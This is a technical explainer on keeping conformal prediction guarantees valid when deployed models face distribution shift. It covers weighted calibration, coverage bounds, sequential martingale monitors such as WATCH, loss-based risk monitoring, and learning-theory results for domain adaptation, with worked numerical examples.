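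Disease-wise thresholds protect against a change in the disease mix. If every disease has at least 90 percent coverage, so does any mixture of them, as long as each disease looks the same as before. That condition can fail when the camera changes. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) fitted such thresholds to a classifier with four classes of skin lesion, then tested it on smartphone pictures from a collection not used to develop it. The classifier's macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and is averaged over the classes, fell from 74 to 55 percent. The prediction sets also became less efficient, which usually means larger. If coverage with disease-wise thresholds drops at a new clinic by more than chance would explain, something besides the disease mix must have changed.

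Good coverage for each group also doesn't ensure good coverage at each hospital. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) studied groups defined by which measurements a patient's record lacked. Group-wise calibration improved the pooled results, but in separate evaluations of each hospital, the gain shrank for all three models and became a loss for one.

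### Weighting the old cases

Suppose a hospital calibrates on a group of patients, 80 percent of whom are under 60. Coverage is 95 percent for the patients under 60 and 70 percent for older patients, so the average is 90 percent. If a second hospital has equal numbers of both, the same threshold gives 82.5 percent coverage there, even though nothing has changed within either age group.

This is covariate shift, and Tibshirani and colleagues correct for it by making the old cases count in the proportions of the new hospital. Each case gets a weight $w(x)$, the density ratio, which is the frequency of input $x$ at the new hospital divided by its frequency at the old one. Here a younger patient gets $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and an older one $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. For a new patient with input $x$, calibration case $i$ then has the share

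$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)}$$

The threshold is the lowest score at which the calibration cases scoring at or below it have shares that total at least $1-\alpha$. This is the ordinary rule when the weights are equal. If the weights are the exact density ratio, coverage is again at least $1-\alpha$ on average over the new hospital's patients.

The denominator includes the new patient's own weight. The patient's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely high. The table shows why this is useful for unusual patients, assuming 99 calibration cases with a weight of 1 each and a 90 percent target.

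| Weight $w(x)$ of the new patient | Share of the total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 90th smallest score |
| 5 | 4.8% | 94th smallest score |
| 11 | 10.0% | Highest score |
| 20 | 16.8% | Infinite |

Once the new patient's share exceeds 10 percent, the calibration cases can no longer add up to 90 percent, and the program returns every diagnosis. This set always contains the correct diagnosis but doesn't narrow the options for the clinician, so it works as a rejection. A patient of a kind the old hospital hardly ever saw gets a very large weight and is therefore rejected. The target and the number of cases determine the cutoff, so no one chooses it separately. With 999 cases, for example, a patient would need a weight above 111 to be rejected.

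*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) analyses a simpler version that leaves out the new patient's weight and uses one threshold for everyone. This version is easier to run but lacks this automatic rejection.

Uneven weights also make a sample less informative. A common formula for the effective sample size is

$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

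If the first hospital's 99 cases include 80 younger and 19 older patients, $\hat{n}$ is about 63, so the coverage after one calibration varies roughly as much as it would with 63 ordinary cases.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. They drew test cases so that some input values became more common, and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. At a 90 percent target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2 percent of the shifted cases. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8 percent.

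In practice, the hospital doesn't know the density ratio. The researchers therefore trained a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it gives input $x$ a probability $\hat{p}$ of being new, the estimated weight is $\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})$, and any constant factor cancels out. Coverage with these estimates was 91.0 percent.

Weights are far harder to estimate from images than from five variables. If two hospitals use different scanners, a good classifier may tell their images apart almost perfectly from details that have no medical meaning. Nearly every new patient would then get an enormous weight and a prediction set containing every diagnosis. If the classifier instead overlooks an important difference, an unusual patient gets an ordinary weight and a misleadingly small prediction set. For a patient unlike anyone at either hospital, the data provide no basis for an estimate.

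The task is easier if the hospital knows what has changed. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of two hospitals that differ only in the share of patients with one sensitive characteristic, such as sex. The weights then require just two percentages, and the second hospital doesn't have to reveal the characteristic for individual patients.

A similar method weights calibration cases by diagnosis to handle a change in the disease mix. Severe eye damage makes up about 18 percent of IDRiD and 5 percent of APTOS, so each severe calibration case would count about 3.5 times. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest taking the disease frequencies from past years' patient records. The method assumes that each disease looks the same in both places. Weighting by type of patient instead assumes that the same input has the same chance of each diagnosis in both places, which unlabelled images cannot confirm.

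### Learning weights from unlabelled images

In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) avoid estimating a density ratio for whole images. Conformal prediction uses only the scores, so they try to make the scores from the old images resemble those from the new ones. Without labels for the new images, they don't know which score belongs to the correct answer. But they can compute a score for every possible answer, and the correct answer's score must lie between the lowest and the highest.

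Each new image's lowest score and highest score form two distributions that bracket the unknown one. The program uses this bracket to calculate an upper limit on the coverage error, averaged over all possible targets. It then adjusts the weights of the calibration cases to minimize this limit. One form of the limit uses a distance from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least effort. For scores on a line, this distance is the area between the two distributions' cumulative curves.

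In a second variant, the researchers replace the highest score with the score of a randomly chosen answer, and the lowest with the score of an answer drawn according to the classifier's own probabilities. This bracket is usually narrower, but the true scores may fall outside it.

The researchers tested both variants on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras and on everyday photographs degraded by fog, noise and other corruptions. They used 300 labelled old images and 300 unlabelled new ones. The table gives average coverage at a 90 percent target.

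| Correction | Wildlife | Mild corruption | Medium corruption | Severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 78.7% | 58.7% | 29.8% |
| Estimated density ratio | 80.3% | 84.0% | 71.7% | 48.2% |
| Lowest and highest scores | 85.2% | 92.7% | 89.4% | 74.7% |
| Random answers | 88.2% | 94.8% | 93.5% | 84.0% |

Both variants did much better than the estimated density ratio, though neither guaranteed 90 percent coverage. Under severe corruption, the average set in the last row contained 266 of the 1,000 possible labels, compared with about 3 without any correction. Sets that large reflect how uncertain the classifier is on such images, but a clinician could do little with a list of more than a quarter of the possible diagnoses.

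The method can also make coverage worse when little or nothing has changed. Correia and Louizos therefore advise checking for a shift before applying the method, so its use still depends on checking whether the deployment data fall inside the range the original guarantee covers.

### How far coverage can fall

A hospital that cannot repair the guarantee may still be able to limit the damage. The total variation distance $d$ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. Once the threshold is fixed, "the set contains the correct diagnosis" is such an event, so its probability can change by at most $d$:

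$$\text{coverage on new patients} \ge 1-\alpha-d$$

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses this result for models whose predictions change the data they later receive. If the target coverage is 90 percent and the distance is 0.05, average coverage is at least 85 percent. Actual coverage can be well above this limit. In the example with two age groups, the distance is 0.3, so the limit is 60 percent, but actual coverage was 82.5 percent.

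*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to data that drift over time. The method gives each calibration case a weight fixed in advance, such as more weight for recent cases. The possible loss of coverage is then a weighted sum of distances between old and new cases, so giving old cases less weight limits the loss when they differ greatly from new ones. On Australian electricity data, ordinary prediction intervals fell far below 90 percent coverage for a long stretch, while the weighted ones stayed close to it.

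When there are only a few categories, anyone can calculate the distance from counts. The shares of the five grades in Messidor-2 differ from those in the APTOS training images by a total variation distance of about 0.15. If only the mix of grades had changed, coverage at the 90 percent target should have been at least roughly 75 percent. Hasan and colleagues measured 63.2 percent with adaptive sets, so the photographs, the patients' eyes or the doctors' grading must have differed too.

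The distance can't be estimated for images by counting how often each one occurs, because no picture occurs twice. It also depends on both the images and their diagnoses, so unlabelled pictures are not enough. Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate without knowing the two probability densities. Even a correct value might be useless. If one scanner adds a thin border that the other doesn't, the distance is 1 and the formula allows coverage to fall to zero, even though the classifier may ignore the border.

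Barber and colleagues get a tighter limit by comparing scores, which reduce each case to a single number and leave out details that the classifier ignores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) goes further by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves, which is often much smaller than the total variation distance. But each score depends on the correct diagnosis, so estimating the curve for the new patients requires labelled cases. By a standard inequality, about 740 are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 everywhere with 95 percent confidence. A hospital with that many labelled cases could recalibrate instead, which would typically bring its coverage within about 1 point of the target.

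## Running tests that warn when a deployed model's data have changed

A hospital that receives labelled cases one at a time would rather not wait for 740 of them before checking for a problem. But an ordinary statistical test has its stated error rate only if someone fixes the sample size in advance. If the hospital ran a new test at the 5 percent level every week and the data never changed, it would have a more than 50 percent chance of a false alarm within 14 weeks.

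Sequential tests keep a running measure of the evidence that the data have changed. They limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if the operator checks that measure after every case for as long as the model is in use. One family of them tests whether a stream of data is exchangeable, using the same kind of scores as conformal prediction.

### Betting against an unchanged stream

Each case first gets a score for how unusual it is, such as the size of the model's error. The test then compares this score with those of all the earlier cases. For case $n$ with score $s_n$, the conformal p-value is

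$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : s_i > s_n\} + u_n\,\#\{i \le n : s_i = s_n\}}{n}$$

where $\#$ counts cases and $u_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties (every case ties with itself). If the hundredth case has the highest score so far, its p-value falls somewhere between 0 and 0.01. If it has the fifth highest, the p-value falls between 0.04 and 0.05.

On an exchangeable stream, the newest case is equally likely to have any rank, which is also the fact used to prove conformal coverage. Its p-value is therefore uniform, or equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The p-values are also independent, because the newest case's rank does not depend on the order in which the earlier cases arrived. A run of very small p-values is therefore evidence that the data have changed.

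To add up this evidence, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and stakes all of it on each p-value before it arrives. The bet is a function $h(p)$ that is never negative and averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. When the p-value arrives, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by $h(p)$, so after $n$ cases it is

$$M_n = h(p_1)\,h(p_2)\cdots h(p_n)$$

If the p-values are uniform, the game is fair, so the player's expected capital after the next bet always equals their current capital. A process with this property is called a martingale, or a test martingale when it is built for testing.

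One possible bet is $h(p) = 0.5\,p^{-0.5}$. It pays 5 times the stake at a p-value of 0.01, breaks even at 0.25 and returns half the stake at 1. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row turn 1 unit into $5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often such a run of luck can happen. For any martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative,

$$P\left(M_n \ge 1/\alpha \ \text{for some } n\right) \le \alpha$$

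To see why, suppose the gambler stops on first reaching $1/\alpha$, and let $q$ be the chance of ever reaching it. The average final wealth is then at least $q/\alpha$. A fair game cannot raise that average above the starting wealth of 1, so $q$ is at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.01$ the threshold is 100, which the gambler with 125 has passed. On an exchangeable stream, however long, the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 percent.

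### A monitor that allows for mild shifts

A test of exchangeability can raise an alarm over a harmless change. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the data stream is no longer exchangeable. But the training data cover young adults well and their risk is easier to predict, so the model doesn't need retraining. A shift to much older patients could be a real problem, as could a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children.

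WATCH, the researchers' monitor, runs two martingales side by side. The main one uses the monitored model's errors, so it needs labels. The second uses only the inputs and scores each one by its distance from its nearest neighbours. When the second martingale passes a preset level, WATCH starts to estimate density ratios with a classifier, much as Tibshirani and colleagues did, and the main martingale switches to a weighted p-value:

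$$p_t = \sum_i w_i\left[\mathbf{1}\{s_i > s_t\} + u_t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i = s_t\}\right]$$

The sum runs over the calibration cases and the new case. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is each case's share of the total weight, as in weighted conformal prediction. If the weights are right and the change is only a covariate shift, the p-values are uniform again and the main martingale is not expected to grow. The model's prediction sets use the same weights, so they also adapt to the shift.

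An alarm from the main martingale means that weighting has not been enough. If the input martingale has also risen, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a covariate shift too severe to correct. If it has stayed low, they diagnose a concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The second diagnosis is less certain, because the input martingale may not have risen yet in response to a covariate shift.

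WATCH also penalises uninformative predictions. When a new case's own weight is so large that the prediction set must include every answer, the program sets $u_t$ to zero, which lowers the p-value and makes an alarm more likely.

The researchers tested WATCH on records of medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconducting materials, and on two collections of corrupted images. In one test, 3,000 medical records arrived in sequence, and those after the 500th came from younger and better-educated patients. Without weighting, coverage rose above its 90 percent target, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed its prediction intervals, kept coverage at the target and avoided the alarm. These results are averages over 200 runs.

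To create harmful changes, the researchers altered the labels in a way that depended on the inputs. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm when each monitor had at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last column covers an earlier method that directly tests whether prediction sets leave out the true label too often.

| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Direct test of errors |
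|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH was no faster than the ordinary martingale here, but it raised fewer unnecessary alarms. The average number of these alarms fell from 34.3 to 12.2 on mildly corrupted photographs, and from 25.4 to 7.3 on handwritten digits. WATCH missed slightly more changes in those two tests (6.6 against 5.9, and 2.9 against 2.4), but fewer under the heaviest corruption of the photographs (0.9 against 1.2).

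The 1 percent limit is less certain to hold for WATCH than for the simple test. Once WATCH begins to adapt, it compares every new case with the same calibration cases, so the p-values are no longer independent. The proof then holds only with fresh calibration data for each case or a calibration set so large that its scores match the true distribution exactly.

A revised version of the paper corrects its main theorem, which had omitted a condition on how new data may depend on the order of earlier data. Without this condition, the p-values may not be independent. The researchers give a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value is uniform on its own. A gambler who uses the second p-value to decide when to bet on the third makes an average profit of 8.3 percent per bet, although the null hypothesis is true. Covariate shift meets the missing condition, so the correction does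 not affect the experiments.

### Changed data and broken guarantees

An alarm from WATCH doesn't establish that coverage has fallen below its target. The null hypothesis assumes that the weights are accurate, so inaccurate weights can also cause an alarm. In one simulation, the classifier was too simple to estimate the weights well, and WATCH raised an alarm even though coverage had gone up.

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) used the pandemic to compare the size of a data shift with its effect on coverage. Lee used a company's supply chain data for eight tasks, including predicting an order's payment terms and the sales office that would handle it. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the records from February to July to reach 90 percent coverage, and tested them on later records. Coverage figures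 are averages over 50 training runs. The change in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's predictions are, comes from a separate set of ten runs.

| Task | Coverage, February to July | Coverage afterwards | Loss in points | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | −1.98 |
| Shipping conditions | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | −0.75 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | −1.27 |
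| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | +0.47 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | Not reported |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | +0.18 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | +0.36 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | +0.03 |

Lee then applied three standard measures of shift. One compares the two samples with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two records are. Another trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The third, common in credit scoring, compares how often values fall into each bin. All three flagged all eight tasks, but the rank correlation between their scores and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19.

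That correlation comes from only eight tasks, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Lee also treated values of the credit-scoring measure above 0.002 as detections, while the usual threshold is 0.1. The classifier's near-perfect score may be due in large part to new transaction numbers, from which it could infer a record's age whether or not anything else had changed. The clearest evidence is the sales-office task, which every measure flagged even though performance barely fell.

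Monitoring the models' confidence would have misled observers in the three worst-affected tasks, because entropy fell. The models became more certain even though their prediction sets missed the truth most of the time. Ordinary change over time does not explain losses this large, because when Lee repeated the exercise entirely within 2018 and 2019, no task lost more than 2 points.

Lee instead proposes checking, before deployment, what share of a model's total feature importance belongs to its most important feature. Across the eight tasks, this share had a correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. But Lee compared five versions of the measure, and only this one was statistically significant. It also worked much less well for random forests and neural networks than for the boosted decision trees in the main study.

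### Monitoring the errors themselves

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore a shift unless it makes the model substantially worse. The operator chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The monitor raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

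where $U$ is a cautious upper estimate of the average loss on the original data and $L_t$ is a cautious lower estimate for the new data. The lower estimate comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold together with a chosen probability, however long the monitoring lasts. If $U$ is 11 percent and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm sounds once the data show an error rate above 16 percent. If the two estimates each have a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

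This is the earlier method that was slower than WATCH in the table. It was slower partly because it requires proof that errors have become more frequent, while a martingale can use any departure from uniform p-values.

The method also covers data that keep drifting, but then it tests the average loss since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. If the error rate is 10 percent for 9,000 cases and then jumps to 30 percent, the overall average does not pass 16 percent until about 3,860 cases later, even before any allowance for chance.

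Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the expected loss at each step instead. They let the gambler bet on the losses directly:

$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\epsilon)\right)$$

Here $z_i$ is the loss on case $i$, between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable average loss. The stake $\lambda_i$ may depend only on earlier cases. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2$, each error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10 percent, the expected wealth stays constant. If the alarm is set to go off when wealth reaches 10, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10 percent, by Ville's inequality. Three errors at the start are enough to trigger the alarm.

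Large violations are much easier to detect than small ones. The best fixed stake would take about 15 cases to turn 1 into 10 if the error rate were 30 percent, and about 190 if it were 15 percent. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that another type of monitor also has a shorter expected delay when the increase in loss is larger.

Timans and colleagues adjusted the stake in their betting method using the mean and variance of recent losses. They tested the method on photographs with a growing share of outliers, on satellite images from years after the training period, and on a ship's turbine that gradually wore out. A plain running average of the losses raised too many false alarms. Among the monitors with a guarantee, the betting method generally had the shortest detection delays.

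All these tests require the correct answer after the prediction. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late or for only some cases, but a label that takes six months delays the alarm by at least six months. If labels are scarce, a second model can predict the missing ones, and people can check a sample to correct for its bias. Suppose the second model's labels give the monitored model an error rate of 8 percent, both overall and on 500 checked cases. If the true rate on the checked cases is 12 percent, the corrected estimate for the whole stream is also 12 percent. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this kind of estimate to sequential monitoring. The checks have to continue during deployment because a shift that harms the monitored model can also make the second model less accurate.

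### A model that adapts under its own monitor

Operators increasingly let a model adjust itself after deployment, and the errors that guide the adjustment are also convenient to monitor. Han, Li and colleagues showed in *The Premise Is the Problem* (October 2026) how using the same errors for both purposes can invalidate the monitor's guarantee. They left three large forecasting models unchanged and added an adapter that used recent errors to correct their forecasts. A test martingale monitored those errors. It averaged 19 bets from the same family as $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$, and an alarm partially reset the adapter and started a period of faster learning.

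The monitor's threshold allowed a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With no corruption added to the data, the monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs on five public data streams, including weather, traffic and electricity use.

One cause of false alarms was the overlap between forecasts. Each forecast covers the next 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes. Their error scores are therefore almost equal, and one high score is followed by a long run of them. In simulations where nothing changed and the error scores used the true parameters, the martingale crossed its threshold in 58 or 59 of 60 runs with overlapping outcomes, compared with 2 or 3 when every forecast had fresh outcomes, which is within the limit set by Ville's inequality.

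Adaptation alone can also break exchangeability. In another simulation without any real change, with the standard warm-up and default starting values, every version that learned the size of the noise while running raised a false alarm in all 60 runs. Versions that kept this estimate fixed raised false alarms in 1 to 3 runs. The scores kept rising while the estimate settled, and the monitor registered the rise as a change in the data.

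On the real streams, the errors of the unadapted models also crossed the threshold in all 45 runs, so the failure did not require the adapter. With immediate feedback, scoring only every 96th forecast reduced crossings from 63 percent to 3 percent. The researchers can prove that this spacing restores the guarantee when the scoring rule is fixed and correct and the noise is independent, but they cannot prove this while the adapter is learning.

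The adapter could also keep its monitor from detecting a lasting change. Han and colleagues introduced such changes and ran a detector on the errors of both the unadapted model and the adapter. Within 960 steps, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs using the unadapted model's errors and in none using the adapter's. The adapter is meant to keep errors small when the world has really changed. But if a faulty sensor is supplying wrong outcomes, the adapter learns to reproduce the fault, and its errors stay too small to trigger an alarm.

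The partial reset that followed an alarm also did damage. With immediate feedback, the full system's forecasts went wildly wrong in 60 of 450 runs, and removing the reset cut this to 1. With delayed feedback, which is closer to real use, the full system failed this way in only 2 runs. But in two realistic feedback arrangements, the adapter forecast less accurately than the unadapted model in 29 of 30 combinations of model and data stream. Keeping the original model running alongside the adapted one gives the monitor a cleaner signal and the operator a model to fall back on.

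### How long an alarm takes

Three small p-values were enough in the worked example only because they came at the start. The bet $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$ is fair on average only because of rare large wins, so in a typical quiet period the gambler loses about 18 percent of the money with every case. After 100 quiet cases, 1 unit has shrunk to about 4 billionths of a unit, and it takes 15 p-values of 0.01 in a row to reach 100 units. After 1,000 quiet cases, it takes 123 such p-values. In practice, the delay can be even longer, because every new case joins the comparison group, so later cases stand out less.

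Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period before the change. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) had reported more encouraging results from simulations, with delays comparable to those of detectors that had approximate knowledge of the data before and after the change. The results are compatible because good performance on particular simulated changes does not rule out long delays in other settings.

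The remedy is to divide the first unit of money among many gamblers, one of whom starts at each case. A gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing before it. The shares add up to at most 1, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total. Late starters get very small shares, but wealth can grow exponentially after a change, so the small shares add little delay. In one set of shares the researchers used, the gambler who starts at case 10,000 receives about 1/266,000 of a unit. This money has to grow about 5.3 million times to reach 20, the threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm limit. If the average of a normal distribution jumps by 1.2 standard deviations, the best possible bets roughly double the money with each case, so this takes about 22 cases. In a simulation of that jump with one fixed bet, the new test was about 350 times faster than the standard one when the change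 came at the latest point the researchers tried.

WATCH limits its losses differently, by dividing its wealth among several strategies. One of these never gains or loses, so total wealth cannot fall below 0.2, but that reserve cannot help to reach the threshold either. The delays in the WATCH table come from changes that occurred only 100 cases after deployment, so they are weak evidence about a model that has run for a year without a change.

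An operator can also get faster alarms by accepting some false ones. In a second set of tests, Prinster and colleagues required only that WATCH run for at least 20,000 cases, on average, before a false alarm. Its delays fell from 116–190 cases to 102–156. At that setting, a service that handles 20,000 cases a day might get a false alarm every day.

None of these methods can protect the first people affected by a change. Suppose that after a change, one case in 100 ends in severe harm. If the alarm comes after 116 cases, WATCH's average delay on the medical data, the chance of at least one severe harm before the alarm is 69 percent. If it comes after 190 cases, the chance is 85 percent.

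A single case, however extreme, almost never triggers the alarm. If the hundredth case is the strangest so far, its p-value is still a random number between 0 and 0.01. Even if the gambler still had the full starting unit, the example bet would reach 100 on this case alone only if the p-value were below 0.000025, which has a 1 in 400 chance. A monitor that depends on labels would also detect a fatal error only after the death. If even one failure is unacceptable, the operator needs a check that can stop the system before it acts, or sufficient evidence of safety before deployment.

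## Mathematical proofs that a guarantee carries over to new data

An operator who cannot monitor a model's errors often has old cases with correct answers and new inputs without them. Learning theorists have worked out what one can prove from these two samples, and every such proof needs some assumption about the missing answers.

### Two worlds with identical inputs

A hypothetical sensor gives readings between 0 and 1, and a classifier marks each reading "safe" or "unsafe". The operator has 1,000 evenly spaced old readings, all safe. There are also 1,000 new readings, one just below each old reading. In world A, every new reading is safe, while in world B they are all unsafe.

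The operator sees the same data in both worlds, so no test of the inputs can tell the worlds apart. If the classifier marks a share $s$ of the new readings as unsafe, its error rate is $s$ in world A and $1-s$ in world B, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one world.

This example is adapted from one in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010). Both worlds satisfy the covariate shift assumption because no reading occurs in both samples, so no reading's correct answer has changed. The assumption is therefore weak whenever inputs rarely repeat, as with photographs.

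A stronger assumption can rule out world B. Suppose the operator knows that readings are unsafe below a single cutoff and safe above it. The lowest old reading is safe, so every reading above it must be safe too. Only the lowest new reading remains in doubt.

### The classic bound and its hidden term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a general bound for a classifier $h$ from a class $H$, such as all cutoffs:

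$$\text{err}_{\text{new}}(h) \le \text{err}_{\text{old}}(h) + \text{disc} + \lambda$$

The discrepancy, disc, compares the old and new inputs. For any two classifiers in $H$, take the share of old inputs on which they disagree and the share of new inputs on which they disagree. The largest difference between these two shares, over all pairs in $H$, is disc. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of old and new error that any single classifier in $H$ can achieve.

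The proof takes three steps. Let $g$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$.

1. If $h$ is wrong on a new input, then either $g$ is wrong too or the two disagree. The new error of $h$ is therefore at most the new error of $g$ plus their rate of disagreement on new inputs.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on old inputs plus disc.
3. On an old input, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their old disagreement is at most the sum of their old errors.

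Adding these up gives the bound.

In the sensor example, if $h$ marks every reading safe, its error on the old data is 0. Two cutoffs disagree on the readings between them, and any such interval contains almost equal numbers of old and new readings, so disc is 0.001. In world A, $\lambda$ is 0 and the bound is 0.1 percent. In world B, the best cutoff gets only one new reading right, so $\lambda$ is 0.999 and the bound is 100 percent. The bound is correct in both worlds, but the operator can't tell which value applies. Stavropoulos (2026) notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that $\lambda$ cannot generally be estimated without labels for the new data.

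The operator can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled inputs, though this may take a lot of data. The margin for sampling error depends on the VC dimension of $H$, the largest number of points that classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way. Classifiers with flat boundaries in ten dimensions have a VC dimension of 11. For these classifiers, the published formula adds a margin of about 21 percentage points at 95 percent confidence with 100,000 inputs from each source, and about 2.4 points with ten million from each.

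Giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones can shrink the discrepancy, but Stavropoulos warns that it can also increase $\lambda$ by an arbitrary amount. Another approach is to train a neural network to produce internal features that look alike for old and new inputs. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the features match and the error on old inputs is low, but the error on new inputs is not. For example, a network could produce the same features for safe old inputs and unsafe new ones.

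### A learner that may refuse

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner refuse to give an answer. It receives labelled old data and unlabelled new data, then either rejects the new data or accepts them and outputs a classifier. With high probability, it must meet two requirements:

- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier's error on the new data is at most $\epsilon$.
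- **Completeness:** if the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, it accepts.

In the basic version, one rule from a known class gives the correct answers for both old and new inputs. This makes $\lambda$ zero and rules out world B. A second version allows noisy or inconsistent labels, but the error limit then grows with $\lambda$, and the researchers prove that no learner can avoid this. Neither version assumes anything about the distribution of the new inputs.

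The learner checks only the properties of the two input distributions that could affect a classifier in the chosen class. Checking whether the distributions are equal would take too many samples, because the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension even in simple cases.

The simplest example is a halfspace, a classifier with a flat boundary. Suppose the boundary is a line through the origin in two dimensions, and the old inputs are spread evenly in all directions. If the labelled data determine the line's direction to within 1 degree, only inputs within 1 degree of the estimated line are in doubt. These inputs lie in two 2-degree wedges, which contain about 1.1 percent of the old inputs. The learner counts how many new inputs fall in the wedges and rejects if the share is too large, such as 30 percent. If the share is 1.5 percent, the error on new inputs is at most 1.5 percent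 plus a small margin for sampling, wherever the other inputs lie.

This check becomes more demanding in higher dimensions. If inputs have 100 dimensions and follow a normal distribution in every direction, an uncertainty of 1 degree would leave about 14 percent of old inputs in doubt.

### Comparing moments

The wedge method fails if the boundary is so far from the centre that every old example has the same label. The data then give almost no information about the boundary's direction. Klivans and colleagues handle this case by comparing moments, which are averages of powers and products of the input variables.

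Suppose the old inputs are standard Gaussian and all ten million old examples are safe. Then, with 95 percent confidence, fewer than about 3 in ten million inputs from the old distribution fall on the unsafe side, so the boundary is at least about 5 standard deviations from the centre. The new inputs might still be concentrated beyond it, so the learner measures their fourth moments. If their average fourth power along every direction is 3, as it is for a standard Gaussian, at most a share $3/5^4$, or 0.48 percent, can lie more than 5 units out in any one direction. Marking everything safe would then be wrong on at most about 0.5 percent of new inputs, even though nobody knows where the boundary is.

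A more general version of this test works for any class whose rules fit closely between two polynomials. If $f$ is the correct rule, these polynomials must satisfy

$$p_{\text{down}}(x) \le f(x) \le p_{\text{up}}(x) \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(p_{\text{up}}-p_{\text{down}})^2\big] \le \epsilon$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}$ is the average over old inputs. The first condition holds for every possible input, including new ones. The second concerns only old inputs, but the squared gap is itself a polynomial. If the polynomials have degree $k$, the squared gap has degree at most $2k$, so matching moments up to that degree ensures that its average is nearly the same on new inputs. The same reasoning applies to a polynomial that the learner fits to the old labels. If it is close to $f$ on the old data, it stays close on the new data, and its sign gives the classification.

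The number of moments grows quickly with their degree. For 100 input variables, there are about 4.6 million moments of degree 4 or less and 47 trillion of degree 10 or less.

The table gives some of the running times that Klivans and colleagues proved for $d$ input variables. Log-concave distributions are a broad family that includes the Gaussian, and those in the table have equal spread in every direction. A tilde means the formula omits logarithmic factors.

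| Class of rules | Old inputs | Noisy labels allowed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave | Yes | Polynomial in $d/\epsilon$ |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | No | $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | Yes | $d^{\tilde O(1/\epsilon^2)}$ |
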